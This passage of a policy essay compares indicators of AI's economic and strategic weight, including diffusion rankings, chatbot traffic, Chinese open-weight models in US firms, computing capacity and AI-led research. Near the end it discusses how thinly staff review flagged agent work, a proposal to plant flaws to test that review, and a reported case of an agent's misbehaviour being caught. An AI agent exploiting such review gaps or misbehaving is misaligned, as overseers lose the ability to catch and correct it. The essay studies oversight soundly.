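| Use of one particular model after its release | Keeps growing for years as people learn | Levels off quickly, and only better models restart growth |
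| Productivity in industries that don't make AI | Rises slowly over decades | Speeds up within a few years |

The third comparison needs care, because people usually switch to a newer model before their use of the old one can level off. A hospital or bank that keeps one approved model for several years would be a good place to study this. The first comparison needs records that consultancies and software firms already hold but rarely publish.

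Productivity outside the AI industry matters most, and governments already publish much of the data. In a July note, the Federal Reserve (2026) proposes watching whether AI's effects stay concentrated in investment or spread to the labour market and overall productivity. It found limited signs of a broad transformation so far, although financial markets had reacted strongly to news about AI. Narayanan expects adaptation to take decades, so a large and lasting acceleration in fields such as health care and retail before about 2030 would be strong evidence against his view. If several more generations of far better models leave those fields much as they are, the view that change will come faster will be hard to defend.

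## Indicators of strategic importance

Productivity figures leave out much of what governments care about. A state may want a technology because it finds weaknesses in a rival's computers or guides its own drones, and neither use needs a popular product or shows up in app-store charts. OpenAI's Sora app topped Apple's chart, but it is hard to see how that added to American power. In July 2026 a Chinese military tender for a cyber training centre required suppliers to build in a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A separate military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

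AI could strengthen a state slowly, by making its whole economy more productive, or quickly, by giving its military and intelligence agencies a capability that a rival lacks. People choose different indicators depending on which of these they think matters more.

### Diffusion and economic power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a state's long-run economic power depends less on inventing first than on spreading inventions widely. His evidence comes from past industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century, Germany led in much of the new chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine-made interchangeable parts across industries, helped by its many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but computing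 spread further through the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States.

*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding's (2023) testimony to a Senate committee, distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs new to the world, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through production. The two usually go together. A country with much more innovation capacity than diffusion capacity has what Ding calls a diffusion deficit, and analysts who count its inventions will overrate it, as they overrated the Soviet Union after World War II.

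He thought China had such a deficit. To measure it, he sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a UN agency's ranking of countries, into innovation and diffusion, and averaged each country's ranks. China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, compared with 26.9 for the United States. Chinese firms were less than half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing in 2018. Only 29 Chinese universities employed anyone who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020–21, compared with 159 in the United States.

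The averages depend on how Ding grouped the indicators, and some indicators, such as links between universities and businesses, measure the potential to spread a technology, not its actual spread. The data are also old, as is his 2023 view that Chinese language models were years behind American ones. By April 2026, Mahmood had put the gap at about seven months in testimony to a House committee, and Graylin had put it at two or three months in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. This weakens Ding's forecast more than his theory. If both countries can build similar models, the difference between them will come from how well they use the models.

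Several recent accounts reverse his assessment and treat diffusion as China's strength. HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarises a paper by Meg Rithmire and Hao Chen, who describe a "diffusion-forward" Chinese strategy of putting AI into factories, robots and logistics. JPMorganChase contrasts an American bet on the most capable models with a Chinese bet on rapid, cheap deployment. But having a strategy to spread AI doesn't show that it has spread. Graylin points out that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations, while Ding had listed robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt. Both claims can be true, because a country with an enormous manufacturing sector will install many robots even if most of its factories have none. Robots per worker and the share of small firms using AI for production would be better measures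 of diffusion.

Ding told the senators that his argument applies less to prestige, control of supply chains and military power, where it may be right to look first at who invents. He thought diffusion mattered even there, since an army can be first to field a weapon and still take years to equip all its units.

### The case for a lead at the frontier

On the opposing view, whoever first builds AI that can do most of what people do will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that rivals may never close it. One reason is that AI companies use their best models to build the next ones, so each better model speeds up research on its successor. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, quote the companies' expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

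A lead might also be decisive without compounding if a state can use it before anyone catches up. Lohn (2026) told a US commission on China in April that the leading models were starting to give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. A state that could find flaws in a rival's networks a few months early could get in, hide, and still be there after the flaws were fixed.

Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses between the two countries, doubts that any such lead would last. He notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years, that a model can need more than 12 months to get through US military certification, and that planners of the recent operations against Iran reportedly used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If rivals can match a model faster than an army can field it, the lead disappears before the army can use it. The nuclear comparison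 supports him less than it seems to, because the United States had used the bomb twice in war before its monopoly ended. Intelligence agencies may also move faster than armies.

So far the evidence on copying favours Graylin. In April 2026 Anthropic kept a model called Mythos Preview from general release because of its cybersecurity abilities. In September, according to the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026), an American developer reported that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well. Anyone can download Zhipu's model. But the committees also say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities. If that is how the gap closed, it could widen again once companies keep their best models to themselves, because outsiders could not collect answers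 from them.

### Website visits in 135 countries

The broadest comparison of who uses whose AI is *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), from the research organisation RAND. It uses Similarweb's web-traffic estimates to compare visits to seven American and 13 Chinese AI services from April 2024 to August 2025. Monthly visits rose from 2.4 billion to nearly 8.2 billion, and American services received about 93% of them in August 2025.

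DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 greatly increased the use of Chinese AI services. Their monthly visits rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February, and their share of the world total rose from 3% to 13%. By August their share had fallen to about 6%, or roughly 500 million visits. Extrapolating from February would therefore have badly overestimated their share, but dismissing the launch would also have been a mistake. The August share was still twice its December level, and over 2025 so far the Chinese share has exceeded 20% in 11 countries and 10% in 30.

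Wang and Siler-Evans looked for reasons why people choose Chinese AI services. Chinese models cost a sixth to a quarter as much as American ones through the interfaces that programmers use, but nearly all users are on free versions. Chinese services had largely caught up on language support. China's embassies announced more AI cooperation than America's, though the researchers doubted that this affected ordinary users. Poorer countries took up Chinese services more, but the correlation with income per head was only −0.25, so income accounts for about 6% of the variation between countries. They conclude that lower quality had probably held Chinese services back, and leave open what drives people's choices now.

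Similarweb doesn't publish how it samples its network of devices, so outsiders can't check its errors. Automated traffic could inflate a service's visits, and a company that moves its users from a website to a phone app will seem to shrink. The count also leaves out models that people download and run themselves, which favours American companies. It excludes use through other companies' software too, which brought Anthropic about 85% of its revenue.

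Usage among programmers is very different. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, counts the tokens, or fragments of text, that those models read and write. Wang and Siler-Evans put the Chinese share there at roughly 16% in August 2025. By February 2026, according to China's state broadcaster CGTN (2026), Chinese models were processing 5.16 trillion tokens and American models 2.7 trillion, which gave Chinese models about two-thirds of the combined total. But OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, while large firms often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. One coding agent rereading its files all night can also use more tokens than thousands of people chatting. It would help if the companies published their active users by country, including app users, and the volume they sell to other businesses.

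### Chinese models inside American products

Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. In a joint report in November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees warned that American firms were coming to depend on these models. They compared this with earlier reliance on cheap Chinese telecoms equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove.

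Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only when an independent developer worked it out.

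IANS reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending is a poor measure of how much the models are used. Outsiders, sometimes including customers, don't know which models a firm runs. Downloads are easier to count, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of those on the leading repository over the previous year. But a firm can serve millions of people from one download, and a script can fetch the same file a thousand times, so a developer who wanted to look popular could easily inflate the count.

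The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and where they came from. It would show which models a firm uses but not how dependent the firm is on them, which is better measured by the time and cost of switching. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. A firm can also keep running a downloaded model whatever Beijing decides later, which it could not do with a model accessed as a service.

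By Ding's theory, Airbnb's use of Qwen is a gain for the United States, because an American firm has adopted a foreign invention at almost no cost. He cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad. The chairmen worry instead about who controls what the models do and who can withdraw later versions. The same download count can therefore support either view.

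### Computing capacity

Training and running AI models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so many analysts treat computing capacity as a measure of national strength. Sarma and colleagues include trends in computing among the few forecasting inputs with predictive value, because these trends follow from the economics of hardware. Chip counts are also harder to embellish than demonstrations.

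Measures of computing capacity still need careful interpretation. By Graylin's figures, American technology firms have committed more than $800 billion a year to building capacity from 2025 to 2027, while China's own chips are one or two generations behind the most advanced Western ones. He also says that China adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, which will matter if power becomes the limit. But spending commitments don't show how many chips are running, and a chip's location doesn't determine who uses it. Ding noted in 2023 that Chinese researchers could legally rent the best American chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, even when they could not buy them.

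Chipmakers know what they have sold and cloud companies know their tenants, but everybody else has to estimate computing capacity from sales, power connections and satellite photographs. A company or government can inflate these estimates by announcing data centres years before they open, or hide capacity by buying through intermediaries. Useful disclosure would cover the chips in operation by type, owner and tenant, and the share of their time used for research, training and serving customers. How the chips are used matters because a data centre used mainly to make video clips adds little to a state's power, though its government could perhaps redirect it in a crisis.

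### How much of AI research AI does

If a lead in AI can compound, the number to watch is how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. No product shows this speedup, and Sarma and colleagues call it the indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability.

Anthropic has published more than most. Claude writes over 90% of the code that the company adopts, but this share is no longer useful for tracking progress because it can barely rise further. Anthropic also uses a six-step scale of automation, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On the second-highest step, AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI instead reports 5.7 days of agent work for every day a human researcher works, which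 can't be compared with Anthropic's figure.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink their plans if AI comes to "substantially" automate more than half of AI research. Whether Anthropic has reached that threshold depends on what "substantially" means. AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of this work at the company, doing large parts of it under close direction. If that counts, Anthropic has passed the threshold, but if AI must lead the work, the company is about halfway there.

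Outside evaluators have checked one company, Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there and reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

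Companies have reasons to overstate or understate how much AI speeds up their research, since a high figure impresses investors and a low one keeps regulators calm. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. By that calculation the public statement was true, but most readers would have assumed a much lower figure.

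Two proposals from 2026 would replace such statements with regular measurement. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list 14 metrics that they want companies to track and governments to collect confidentially, perhaps as industry totals. The easier ones include the number of researchers, the split of computing between activities, and a list of what AI systems may do without human approval. Another is computing's share of research spending, which should rise as machines replace people, though it would also rise if chips became more expensive. Chan and colleagues stress that no metric works alone. For example, more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions is much more worrying if defects in AI's work are also increasing.

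Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, focus on whether people can still catch mistakes. They note that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week and that people read about 50. They propose planting deliberate flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the software and the staff. American airports test their screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A company running this test on itself could plant easy flaws, so an outsider should choose them. Apollo does this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the idea, but that doesn't make it a bad idea.

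Another indicator is how long a company takes to respond when an AI agent misbehaves. In one case, OpenAI's software flagged an agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes, a person began looking three minutes later, and the company stopped the agent two and a half hours after that. Lengthening delays would suggest that the reviewers were overwhelmed, and such delays are harder to exaggerate than claims about speed.

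### Withheld models, security flaws and government controls

Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so outsiders' estimates of the frontier are always somewhat low. But a company can also exaggerate what a withheld model can do, because outsiders can't test it. Graylin argues that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was as good at cybersecurity as the withheld Mythos Preview. If so, either Mythos Preview was less exceptional than reputed or companies were already selling something dangerous. Dated test results from an independent body, given confidentially to governments where necessary, would help show which was true.

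Security flaws found by AI offer firmer evidence, because the software's maker can confirm that a flaw is real. Lohn cites XBow, a company whose AI topped a leaderboard last year for finding flaws in exchange for rewards. Raw counts are easy to inflate with trivial bugs and miss the most important finds, since attackers keep theirs secret and defenders usually wait for a repair before publishing. Software makers could report how many serious flaws AI found, what each cost to find and how long the repair took. Attacks also provide evidence, but only after the harm is done. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions this autumn with a Chinese AI tool running on a DeepSeek model.

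Government restrictions are another clue, since officials don't usually restrict gadgets. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Lawfare reported in October. Such controls also make ordinary measures such as user numbers misleading, because a withdrawn model loses all its users just when a government has judged it most important.

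Politics or caution might also explain a control, so it is hard to say how much it reveals about the model. Bot Mutiny reports that in a lawsuit the government withheld all 60 pages it had found on its pre-release reviews of models, including a seven-page framework from July. Officials could publish the criteria, the number of models reviewed and the length of each delay without revealing how to build a weapon.

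### The indicators compared

Business surveys and productivity statistics cover the domestic economy, and the other indicators add the international and security side. The delays are rough.

| Indicator | Weight | What it measures | Delay | Main distortion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI | Economic | Adoption | Weeks | Wording of the question | Census Bureau |
| Output per hour outside the AI industry | Economic | Effect on production | Years | Unrecorded spending on reorganisation | Government statistics |
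| Diffusion rankings | Economic | Ability to spread technology | One to several years | Choice of indicators | Ding |
| Website visits by country | Economic, some strategic | Public use of chatbots | Months | Omits apps, downloads and business use | Wang and Siler-Evans |
| Downloads of open-weight models | Both | Developers' interest | Days | Repeated or unused downloads | Bot Mutiny, on the House report |
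| Computing capacity | Both | Ability to train and run models | Months | Announced, rented or hidden chips | Chip sales and company accounts |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | Strategic | Whether a lead could compound | Months, if published | Companies' own definitions | Pistillo and colleagues |
| Planted flaws that escape review | Strategic | Human control of AI research | Not yet in use | Easy flaws, or reviewers who expect a test | Pistillo and colleagues |
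| Time until a rival matches a model | Strategic | How long a lead lasts | Months | Unreleased models on either side | House Homeland Security and China Select Committees |
| Serious security flaws found by AI | Strategic | Usefulness in attack and defence | Weeks to months | Trivial bugs counted, secret ones missed | Software makers; Lohn |
| Government limits on releases | Strategic | Officials' judgement of risk | Days, but reasons may stay secret | Politics and secrecy | Lawfare; Bot Mutiny |
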